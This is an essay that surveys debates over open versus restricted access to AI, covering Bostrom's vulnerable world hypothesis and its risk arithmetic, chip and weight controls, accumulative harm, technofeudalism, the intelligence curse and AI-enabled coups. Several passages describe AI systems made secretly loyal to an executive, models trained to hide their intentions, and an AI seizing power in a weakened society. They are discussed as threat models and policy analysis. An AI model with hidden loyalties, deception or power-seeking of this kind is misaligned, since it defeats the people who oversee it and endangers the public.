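Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption gives reason to doubt that defenders will take up AI as fast as attackers do. A hospital, for example, has to work around budgets, contracts and old machines. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up. At least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and in about a quarter of those the hacker exploited a flaw in a system. Defenders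 also have to fix the flaws they find, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that new frontier models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

One reply is that the slowest organisations don't always have to do the work themselves. When a browser maker improves its phishing filter, millions of people get the improvement without changing their habits. Defence can also be fairly cheap. Axios reports that Aisle, a security company, searches well-protected code at a fraction of the cost of a brute-force search with frontier models. It does this by combining proprietary models with open-source ones trained on its own expertise.

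For organisations that central updates don't reach, Kapoor and Narayanan want investment in AI-assisted security tests, and rewards for people who report flaws. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give a large company a strong reason to secure its equipment, but a small hospital would still lack the staff to do so.

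Public money would have to fill much of the gap, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They think this is one reason restriction remains tempting.

### How much time there is

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. It expects a profound jump in capabilities from developments it thinks are two to ten years away. Societies have often needed longer than that to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm.

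Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing. He would begin with liability, mainly for users and for the companies that provide AI to them. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to have the power to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. He exempts consumer hardware, so people could presumably still run models at home. Buterin is wary of central authority, but he accepts this drastic power because he thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

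Barak is less sure that societies would use the extra time. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have responded slowly to climate change, and he suspects that AI may be more like climate change, with harm that is gradual, spread out and politically contested. If so, a pause without preparation would only postpone the problem. To deal with the shortage of time, Narayanan and Kapoor propose starting now with measures that would be useful anyway, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections.

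### Harm that nobody can repair

The case for adaptation is weakest when the harm can't be remedied. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could cause permanent damage if people fail to check them even briefly. Society then has to rely entirely on avoidance and defence, and it can't learn from its first failure the way a bank learns from a fraud.

For bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the danger existed before AI and that the same barriers still apply, such as controls on dangerous materials and checks on synthetic biology orders. This argument holds if AI only increases the number of people who try, but it is less reassuring if AI also helps them get past the barriers. Barak says he is less sure of the balance in biology than in software. He would keep model refusals to "buy time" for stronger defences, though he expects open models to eventually make the refusals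 ineffective.

Buterin argues that defences can be worth having even if they are far from perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. The risk of failure deters only attackers with something to lose. Against a cult that wants everyone to die, itself included, a defence would help only if it actually stopped the attack.

Superintelligence poses the other problem of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the measures they favour, including the release of open models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if they are wrong about the technology. They advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A government could stop the next release, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

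## The view that wide access leads to catastrophe unless it is restricted

People who want to restrict access focus on attacks that a society might not survive to learn from. They can concede that nearly all misuse will be fraud and vandalism, because a single event that society couldn't recover from would still be a catastrophe.

### An invention nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care, and that it cannot un-invent a technology once it has been discovered.

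Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard didn't know this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from common materials. Szilard might have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed why. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, a few cities burn before the government confiscates the materials, raids homes and executes people who hide them. He also describes a worse scenario in which factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

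Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, in which police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

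Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far worse than either world war but short of an existential catastrophe, so humanity could recover even if the hypothesis is true. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false.

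Wide access to AI is most relevant to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. AI matters here mainly because it might make a difficult weapon easy to build. The more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom would expect civilisation to fall within a few years.

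His other types don't require anyone to want a catastrophe. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as a nuclear first strike that would leave them almost unharmed. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating, as it would be if global warming were much more severe. Type-0 is an accident that people couldn't foresee with ordinary care. Restricting public access to AI would do little about Type-2a, because that danger comes from states.

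Bostrom considers milder remedies before drastic ones. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, much as Buterin recommends, can buy time, but it isn't enough if the dangerous ones keep their advantage however far both kinds advance. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing thorough enough to catch an attack while someone is still preparing it, and global governance, because if a single country refused to watch its own citizens, someone there could start a pandemic that kills billions elsewhere.

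### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a disaster and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given period. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a million people each have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends on Np, the expected number of disasters. With ten million people, Np is 10 and the chance is about 99.995%. Bostrom argues more generally that as the number of actors grows, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches certainty.

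The number p combines the chances that a person wants to cause a disaster, is able to, and gets past whatever defences exist. Suppose again that there are a million people, and that one in 100,000 has the intent, one in ten of those has the competence, and one in ten competent attempts succeeds (all invented figures). Ten people then have the intent, Np is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the chance of a disaster is about 9.5%. If AI makes all ten competent, Np rises to 1 and the chance to 63%, even though nobody has become more malicious. Much of the dispute over wide access is about how much AI can increase competence.

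Estimates of how many people have such intent are guesses. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that group would reduce the risk by less than half. If Np is 1, the risk falls from 63% to 39%, but if Np is 10, it falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely and puts the likely benefit of halving the group at 5% to 10% of the risk. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

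Competence is also uneven. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of causing the disaster and everyone else has none. The average across the million is still one in a million, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, almost the same as before. But the authorities now have to find ten people instead of watching a million. Bostrom suggests screening laboratory staff more closely during the first years of a dangerous biological technology, when only specialists can use it. This would work less well if AI gave outsiders the specialists' skills.

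Assuming independence can make the risk look too high. For example, there might be only a 10% chance that the method a model suggests works at all, and if it does, each person might have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each person's average chance is again one in a million, but nine times out of ten everybody fails, so the total risk is about 10% rather than 63%. A year without a disaster would then be good evidence that the method doesn't work, but it would not be evidence about the next model's methods.

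One attack may also inspire imitators. This doesn't change the chance of a first disaster, but it matters a great deal if civilisation could survive one disaster but not ten. If the expected number of disasters, Np, is 1 and there is no imitation, the chance of ten or more in the same period is about one in nine million. The formula is therefore much more worrying for a pathogen that needs only one release than for attacks on single cities or power grids.

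Defences reduce p for everyone. If they stop 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the 63% chance of disaster falls to 9.5%. But if that is the risk for one year, and neither attackers nor defenders improve, the risk over ten years is 63% again. If defenders instead halve the remaining risk every year, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, and the chance that a disaster ever happens stays below about 18%. So a society with wide access has to keep lowering its yearly risk, even as models improve. Supporters of restriction doubt that defenders can achieve this, though supporters of adaptation think they can.

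### Keeping chips and weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy that would mostly limit competence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours attack and could cause catastrophic harm. They call the case debatable when a technology favours attack but the harm stays local.

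Proponents of this view expect attackers to have the advantage in biology because a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Cures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. For infrastructure, they point to the patch gap, the time in which attackers can exploit a flaw on systems that haven't yet received the fix. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the operator has missed. A popular browser gets frequent updates, but the computers that run a power station or waterworks can go unpatched for years or even decades, because they can't be switched off for maintenance, depend on old software, or run programs whose makers have gone out of business.

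The case for restriction is stronger for biology than for infrastructure, because a single release of a pathogen might cause a catastrophe. A long power cut can kill people and still leave a country able to repair its grid, so the infrastructure argument mainly concerns disasters that societies recover from. Even in biology, not all defence is as slow as developing a cure. Buterin's air filters would work against a pathogen that nobody had identified, if people had already installed them. The argument also assumes that AI can give amateurs the skills they lack, which is still in dispute.

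The policy would restrict three things, starting with advanced AI chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records. Chips could also report their rough location, stop working without regular authorisation, and block connections to unapproved clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

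Companies would also protect model weights by limiting which employees could reach them, vetting staff more thoroughly and watching for insiders who might leak a model on principle. Governments would agree not to allow the release of open weights for models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist, which is much narrower than banning all open models. The security is meant to stop terrorists rather than rival superpowers, because keeping superpowers out would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a public release could be far worse than theft by a superpower, since terrorists are more likely to build bioweapons.

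Companies offering AI services would check customers' identities, filter inputs and outputs, and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access through a trusted access programme. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable by default if someone used their systems to cause serious harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing for developers, because good practice changes too fast for most agencies to prescribe it.

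Chip controls have a weakness that uranium controls don't. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used for a model and its performance on standard tests, which supports using chip controls to hold back the most advanced models. But matching an expert virologist is a fixed target that takes less and less computing to reach, and chip controls don't stop people from downloading finished models, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

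The policy therefore depends heavily on the rule about releasing weights, which has to bind every capable developer. Companies in China, France and the United States all publish strong open-weight models, so at least three governments would have to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did in securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, a less encouraging example because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme after joining it. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to monitor, because publication happens in the open, but it wouldn't stop a thief or an anonymous leaker.

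### Harms that pile up

Civilisation might also fail without any single decisive attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual picture of a sudden disaster with an "accumulative" one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions to markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. Each disruption looks survivable, but together they make society more fragile, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another and the collapse becomes irreversible.

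This directly challenges the hopeful view of chronic harm. Fraud equal to 0.3% of national income looks bearable as a financial loss, but less so if it also makes people stop believing their bank, their doctor and the official who warns them about an epidemic.

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how this might happen in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales assumes a world much like the one supporters of wide access imagine, in which power is spread among many people and institutions, events move slowly enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions.

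He suggests four ways AI could make such a world less able to deal with trouble. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks could use up the staff and money governments need for other problems, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where health services had little spare capacity at the peaks. False information could keep people from agreeing on what is wrong. And the rich could buy protection for themselves and lose interest in fixing the problem for everyone else, a likely result of the private gates Hammond predicts.

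A simple model shows why a threshold might exist. Suppose a society suffers 10 units of damage a year. It can repair 12 units a year, minus a tenth of a unit for each unit in its backlog of unrepaired damage. With a backlog of 15 units, it repairs 10.5 during the year and the backlog shrinks to 14.5. If one bad year pushes the backlog to 25, it can repair only 9.5, so the backlog grows to 25.5 and keeps growing. The yearly damage is the same in both cases, but the society never catches up once its backlog exceeds 20.

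Bales describes three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. A small group could exploit the weakness to gain lasting control. An AI system could seize power more easily than it could in a healthy society. Or people could hand over most decisions to AI to avoid losing to competitors, until nobody could take those decisions back. The third route resembles Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does the same. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people.

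None of this shows that chronic harm will end in collapse. Kasirzadeh does not specify the critical thresholds, so nobody can yet measure how close a society is to one. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. He accepts that harms can also offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads governments to regulate AI more carefully, and that AI could make governments more capable. The threshold in the model above depends on unrepaired damage reducing the ability to repair. If damage instead prompts people to spend more on repairs, as disasters often have, the threshold disappears.

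The argument also gives only limited support to restricting access. Restriction could reduce cyberattacks and the spread of weapons, but it could worsen two other harms Bales lists, surveillance and the concentration of wealth and power. He notes that a handful of countries already hold most of the resources needed to benefit from AI.

### When the protection is the danger

The surveillance Bostrom describes would be more intrusive than any in history. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. He offers it as an illustration of what a very vulnerable world might require, and says he has not settled whether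 it would be desirable overall.

Bostrom names the main objections himself. A despot could use the system to crush any rebellion, and a majority could use it to persecute people who live differently. If bad rulers took control of a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Even with honest officials, the system could flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were planning mass murder, and the system recognised all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were lost, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Human reviewers could clear many of those flagged, but they would have to work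 quickly and almost never release a real attacker.

Surveillance might also create more attackers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group, and that totalitarian rule drives people into it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. The objection also becomes weaker as surveillance stops more attacks. If surveillance stopped half of them, the residual would only have to double to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped 90%, the residual would have to grow tenfold.

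Ćirković would rather reduce totalitarianism and map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. The map would help governments restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everybody. But it could also help attackers find dangerous technologies, so its owners would have to keep parts of it secret, and Bostrom's story about Szilard shows how hard it can be to keep such secrets.

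Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear threat because there may be no time to build the system once one appears. Someone could publish a dangerous method, and others could use it within days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more brutal one built in a panic. But people in a panic might equally use the existing system brutally.

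For most purposes, he recommends starting with much narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so private buyers wouldn't need their own machines, and suppliers could check who their customers are. Such measures, like the chip controls Hendrycks and colleagues propose, apply to particular materials and machines rather than to everyone's private life. They would cover fewer threats but do less damage if a bad government took them over. Restrictions on AI itself carry a different danger, because whoever decides who may use the strongest models gains power over everyone who may not.

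## The view that power concentrates and wide access does not last

Power over AI could end up in a few hands even if no government restricted access to it. Someone who runs a free model at home may still sell her goods through one company's website, keep her records on another's computers and vote in a state that no longer needs her work.

People who hold this view describe several ways power could concentrate, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Companies might overcharge customers who can't afford to leave, which would show up in fees and in how rarely customers switch. Political leaders might stop serving people whose work they no longer need, which would show up in tax law, public spending and whether voters can still remove a government. Or a small group might seize power outright, which may leave no gradual trend to measure, so the danger has to be judged beforehand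 from who controls the strongest AI and the armed forces.

These three routes together make the strongest case for concentration, because only one has to succeed. If, for illustration, the routes were independent and each had a 30% chance over the next few decades, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But political neglect and a seizure of power both depend on AI replacing people in important jobs, so they would probably happen together or not at all, which lowers the total. Rent-taking is also much milder than a coup, because it would leave models as easy to obtain as before while making them less useful to their owners.

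### Rent in place of profit

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist who was Greece's finance minister in 2015, popularised the term technofeudalism with his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he says in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). Profit in this sense comes from making things and selling them in competition with others. Rent comes from owning something other people need, as medieval lords owned land.

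Varoufakis (2026), in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, argues that the new lords own cloud capital, networked machines that influence people's behaviour instead of producing goods for sale. His example is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Alexa learns what a user likes from her requests, so its suggestions improve and she comes to trust them. It then recommends an electric bicycle made by another company, and she buys it. Amazon takes up to 40% of the price, which Varoufakis calls cloud rent. On a $1,000 bicycle that could be $400, leaving the maker $600 to cover wages, parts and profit.

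Varoufakis denies that Amazon's website is a market, because buyers and sellers meet there only if an algorithm matches them. He compares the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, except that it serves a private owner. Manufacturers become vassals who pay to reach their customers, and ordinary users become "cloud serfs". Users can leave, but each review or video they contribute without pay makes the platform more valuable and harder to leave. An Uber driver who quits, for example, loses the ratings she has earned.

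The writer Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), had already attacked earlier versions of this theory, especially that of the French economist Cédric Durand. He sees Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that produces search results at great expense. The owner of a waterfall can charge rent for its use without doing any work, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. Morozov asks why companies would do this if they merely collected rent. A rival with enough money could index the same web pages, so he doesn't count the high cost of entry as rent.

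Morozov also thinks that talk of feudalism hides the role of the state. Under feudalism, landholders divided political authority among themselves. The American government, by contrast, helped build Silicon Valley through military spending and remains closely tied to it. He concedes that weaker countries in Europe and Latin America may have lost power to American technology firms.

Varoufakis concedes that these companies invest as ruthlessly as Ford once did. But he doesn't consider Google's search results a commodity, because Google doesn't sell them to the people searching, and he thinks the companies' investment gives them power over users' choices. He also denies that rivalry between platforms is market competition. He thinks platforms fight over users much as medieval lords lured peasants away from each other, with little competition on price. In *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022),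 Durand defends the comparison with feudalism on other grounds, stressing how socially regressive digital capitalism is.

Varoufakis admits that economists struggle to separate profit from rent, and that what to call the system is a matter of judgement. The name matters little to a shopkeeper who depends on a platform. Morozov himself agrees that technology companies trap their users and buy up challengers. A more useful test is whether a platform can raise its fees or worsen its terms without losing many customers. If it can, it has much of the power Varoufakis describes, even if the system is still capitalism.

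### What AI would add

Platforms had this power before ChatGPT, but Varoufakis expects AI to increase it greatly. An assistant that remembered years of conversation would keep a user company and learn her tastes, her disappointments, and how far it could push her before she objected. He thinks switching to a competitor's assistant would feel more like a divorce than changing shops.

Varoufakis also argues that cheap AI gives companies a stronger reason to lock in their customers. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek offered a free rival to ChatGPT that had cost far less to build, the large technology companies saw that a newcomer could wipe out their profits from selling AI. Fees from customers who cannot easily leave are safer than those profits. If he is right, free models could push companies towards the kind of power that supporters of open models hope to break.

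He predicts that companies that only sell AI will have to change or fail. That had not happened by November 2026, when the leading developers still charged for their flagship models by the token. Users might also avoid the trap by keeping their history on their own devices and letting any model they choose read it, which would be close to the loyal personal AI Buterin wants. Open models make this technically possible, but shops and banks would still have to agree to deal with these assistants.

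### Protection in return for loyalty

People may also accept dependence because it keeps them safe. In *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2012) writes that people used to install their own antivirus software and firewalls, but by 2012 many were leaving security to companies such as Apple and Google, which controlled their devices or stored their data. He compares these users to vassals who pledged allegiance to a lord in return for protection.

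Schneier considers relying on internet companies for security a good bargain for most individuals and small firms, because the companies are much better at it. But customers can't inspect the protection and find it hard to take their data elsewhere. Companies can also act arbitrarily, and Schneier gives the example of a Kindle owner who lost access because Amazon objected to where the customer lived. Medieval lords and vassals eventually formalised what each owed the other, but internet companies give their customers very few assurances.

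If a society depended on reactive defence, it would push more people into this bargain, because large platforms notice new attacks sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new kind of break-in hits one small firm in a thousand each day. A platform protecting 100,000 firms would see about 100 break-ins on the first day. If it protected all its customers within three days, each would face a risk of about 0.3%. An independent shop that took 60 days to hear of the attack and install a fix would face a risk of about 6% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). The platform would have this advantage with every new method of attack.

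Defence is also cheaper when many customers share the cost. If adequate security costs a small firm $50,000 a year on its own, and a platform can protect 100,000 such firms for $50 million a year, the platform spends $500 per firm. It could charge each firm $20,000 and still be cheaper than the firm's own security. Most of that price would be rent, and the platform could raise it as the world outside became more dangerous. Competing platforms would push the price back towards $500, but only if firms could switch without losing protection during the move. Chronic harm could therefore strengthen the platforms even if they had no part in causing it, just as it would fill Hammond's private estates.

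Schneier's remedy is government. In Europe, centralised states and the rule of law undermined feudalism by giving lords and vassals more security than their private arrangements did. He wants laws that limit what companies can do with people's data, require them to delete it on request and make them liable for mishandling it. A government that relied on the same companies to protect its own computers might hesitate to pass them.

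### When the powerful no longer need people

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a more fundamental loss of power. The name is based on the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil neglect their citizens because such governments don't need them to be productive.

The argument begins with the claim that powerful people have reasons to look after everyone else, because states and companies need workers. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes the political side of this, drawing on an earlier essay by Laine. A strong economy needs an educated workforce with a good deal of independence, and once those workers have enough power, they demand democracy and then a share of the wealth.

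Next, AI becomes able to do their work more cheaply, including starting a company. Wealth then comes mainly from owning AI and the machines it runs on. Governments can still pay for schools and hospitals out of habit or kindness, or because the law requires it, but their power no longer depends on having healthy, educated citizens. Citizens also find it harder to object, because a strike achieves little when employers don't need the strikers.

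Laine adds in an earlier essay that fortunes might stop changing hands. If everyone has an equally good AI to manage their investments, everyone earns the same return. A person who starts with $1 billion then stays 20,000 times richer than a person who starts with $50,000, however fast both fortunes grow. Wide access to good AI advice doesn't solve this problem, because it is a premise of the argument.

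In Laine's best case, the future resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but almost nobody can move up in society. Norway is also a reason for hope, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country with working courts and elections may keep them for some time after its economy no longer depends on most of its people.

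Alexander doubts that the fortunes would last. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax idle billionaires once the economy no longer needed entrepreneurs. If taxes kept the return on a fortune below the economy's growth rate, the fortune's share of total wealth would shrink. With a 4% after-tax return and 6% economic growth, that share would halve in about 36 years, even if the owner spent nothing. But this remedy requires governments to keep obeying voters when they no longer need workers, which Drago and Laine doubt would happen.

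Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible and use that time to spread ownership of AI. They favour tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them, and models that a small business can easily train on its local knowledge. They compare this to the personal computer. Without it, they think computing would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power.

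### Misuse as a reason to centralise

Spreading AI widely also gives it to criminals and terrorists, and fear of them gives governments a reason to take control of AI. Drago and Laine think proposals to lock down the AI companies or merge them into one national project are politically unrealistic for now. They expect this to change after a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of an existential catastrophe that suggests worse may follow.

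They don't expect an authority created in an emergency to give up its power afterwards. Their example is the Soviet Union, where Marxist-Leninist theory called for a temporary dictatorship to prepare the way for a society without a state. In practice, the dictatorship gave Stalin enormous power, and the state had no incentive to dissolve itself.

This is a serious problem for the hopeful picture of chronic harm, because an attack that civilisation easily survives could still end wide access. Whether wide access lasts depends as much on how governments react to attacks as on how often attacks succeed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack frightening enough to make a permanent clampdown possible. If every such attack led to a clampdown, the chance that wide access lasted 30 years would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If only one in three did, the chance would be about 60%.

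Governments have sometimes kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, but they don't always react this way. The US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. That decision is weak evidence of what it would do after an attack that killed thousands of people.

Drago and Laine conclude that defence has to come first. They want governments to fund it on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The projects would include screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. Supporters of adaptation want many of the same projects to prevent harm, but Drago and Laine also want them to give governments less reason to centralise AI.

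### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a more sudden loss of freedom in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, far beyond any AI that existed when they wrote.

Even dictators have needed other people to fight for them and run the government. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 99% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, the chance is about 90%. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, and a plot can succeed despite some refusals, so the difference would be smaller in practice. But the difference helps explain why replacing soldiers with machines could be dangerous even in a stable democracy.

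Military robots might be openly designed to obey one person. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders. An army that feared falling behind a rival might then deploy them without deciding what they should do if an order was illegal.

A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could also order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on, until an army bought military systems that had it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

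Exclusive access to the best AI would make both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer organisations to be able to compete as training becomes more expensive, and governments might merge those that remain. If AI can do AI research, the first project to reach that point could pull far ahead. Power could also concentrate inside the project if executives demanded unrestricted use of models that their staff can't use, and then replaced the staff.

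Military AI could enable a coup if it obeys its commander too readily or secretly serves someone else. Someone with vastly better hacking tools could also take over an army's robots, or a company could secretly build a force of its own. That force might not need to be large, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. An elected leader might not need force, and could instead use AI for surveillance, propaganda and finding gaps in the constitution.

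Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the argument rests on the expected abilities of future systems. Warning signs would include an army that buys all its AI from one supplier, outside auditors who can't inspect that AI for hidden loyalties, and executives who use a company's strongest model without supervision. High fees or rising inequality would be very weak evidence of this danger.

Davidson and colleagues think that a takeover would remain difficult if everyone had the same capabilities, because groups could check each other. Still, they recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent institutions rather than publishing everything. They also recommend buying military AI from more than one supplier and avoiding a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A nonproliferation rule that keeps weapons-design AI away from terrorists also leaves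 it with a few executives and officials, unless the government gives other institutions access.

### Plan A and the default it tries to avoid

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a more hopeful scenario, *Plan A*, in July 2026. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he stresses that the opinions are his own. The scenario begins in a world heading for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. By default, Alexander writes, this "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy".

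His reasoning is mostly about speed. He fears that within a year or two the world could go from fairly normal to completely under the control of a superintelligence. Even a competent government would struggle to respond in that time. Owners who controlled the system could rule everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, humanity might not survive. In this default scenario, there would be no time for decades of chronic harm.

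In *Plan A*, the United States and China avoid this outcome by agreeing to control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies continue to train AI there, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together, and everyone in the world can use the results. The public has wide access to a monitored service, while the two governments control the machines. Each citizen also receives a share of the wealth as a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy".

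Drago and Laine distrust plans that put AI under central control. Two governments with that control could abuse their power together, though each would have a reason to expose the other's cheating. The arrangement would also be hard to sustain. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on its own computers, and inspectors could no longer expect to find every machine capable of it. Wide access might then return even if governments opposed it.

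Alexander's claim that extinction and oligarchy are the only likely outcomes by default depends on a forecast of a fast intelligence explosion. If progress stays gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, competitors have time to catch up and legislatures to act.

### Whether open models and competition prevent it

Supporters of open models reply that anyone who can run a capable AI is harder to exploit or overpower. This is partly right about rent-taking, because a free model limits what its rivals can charge for similar abilities, and a small security company can build a competing service on it. But a free model doesn't bring a shop the customers who buy everything through Amazon. Laws that let the shop take its data and reviews to another platform would help it more, because they would make it easier to leave.

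Open models could help people start businesses, organise and check what officials tell them. Alexander suggests that if several large companies were in a stalemate, or many institutions ran open-source AI, nobody might be strong enough to overthrow the government, and normal democratic rules would continue to apply. But open models also let even the smallest employer replace its staff, so they don't make human work necessary again. People who can't earn a living would need votes that still count and a share in the wealth that AI produces, and access to open models doesn't provide either.

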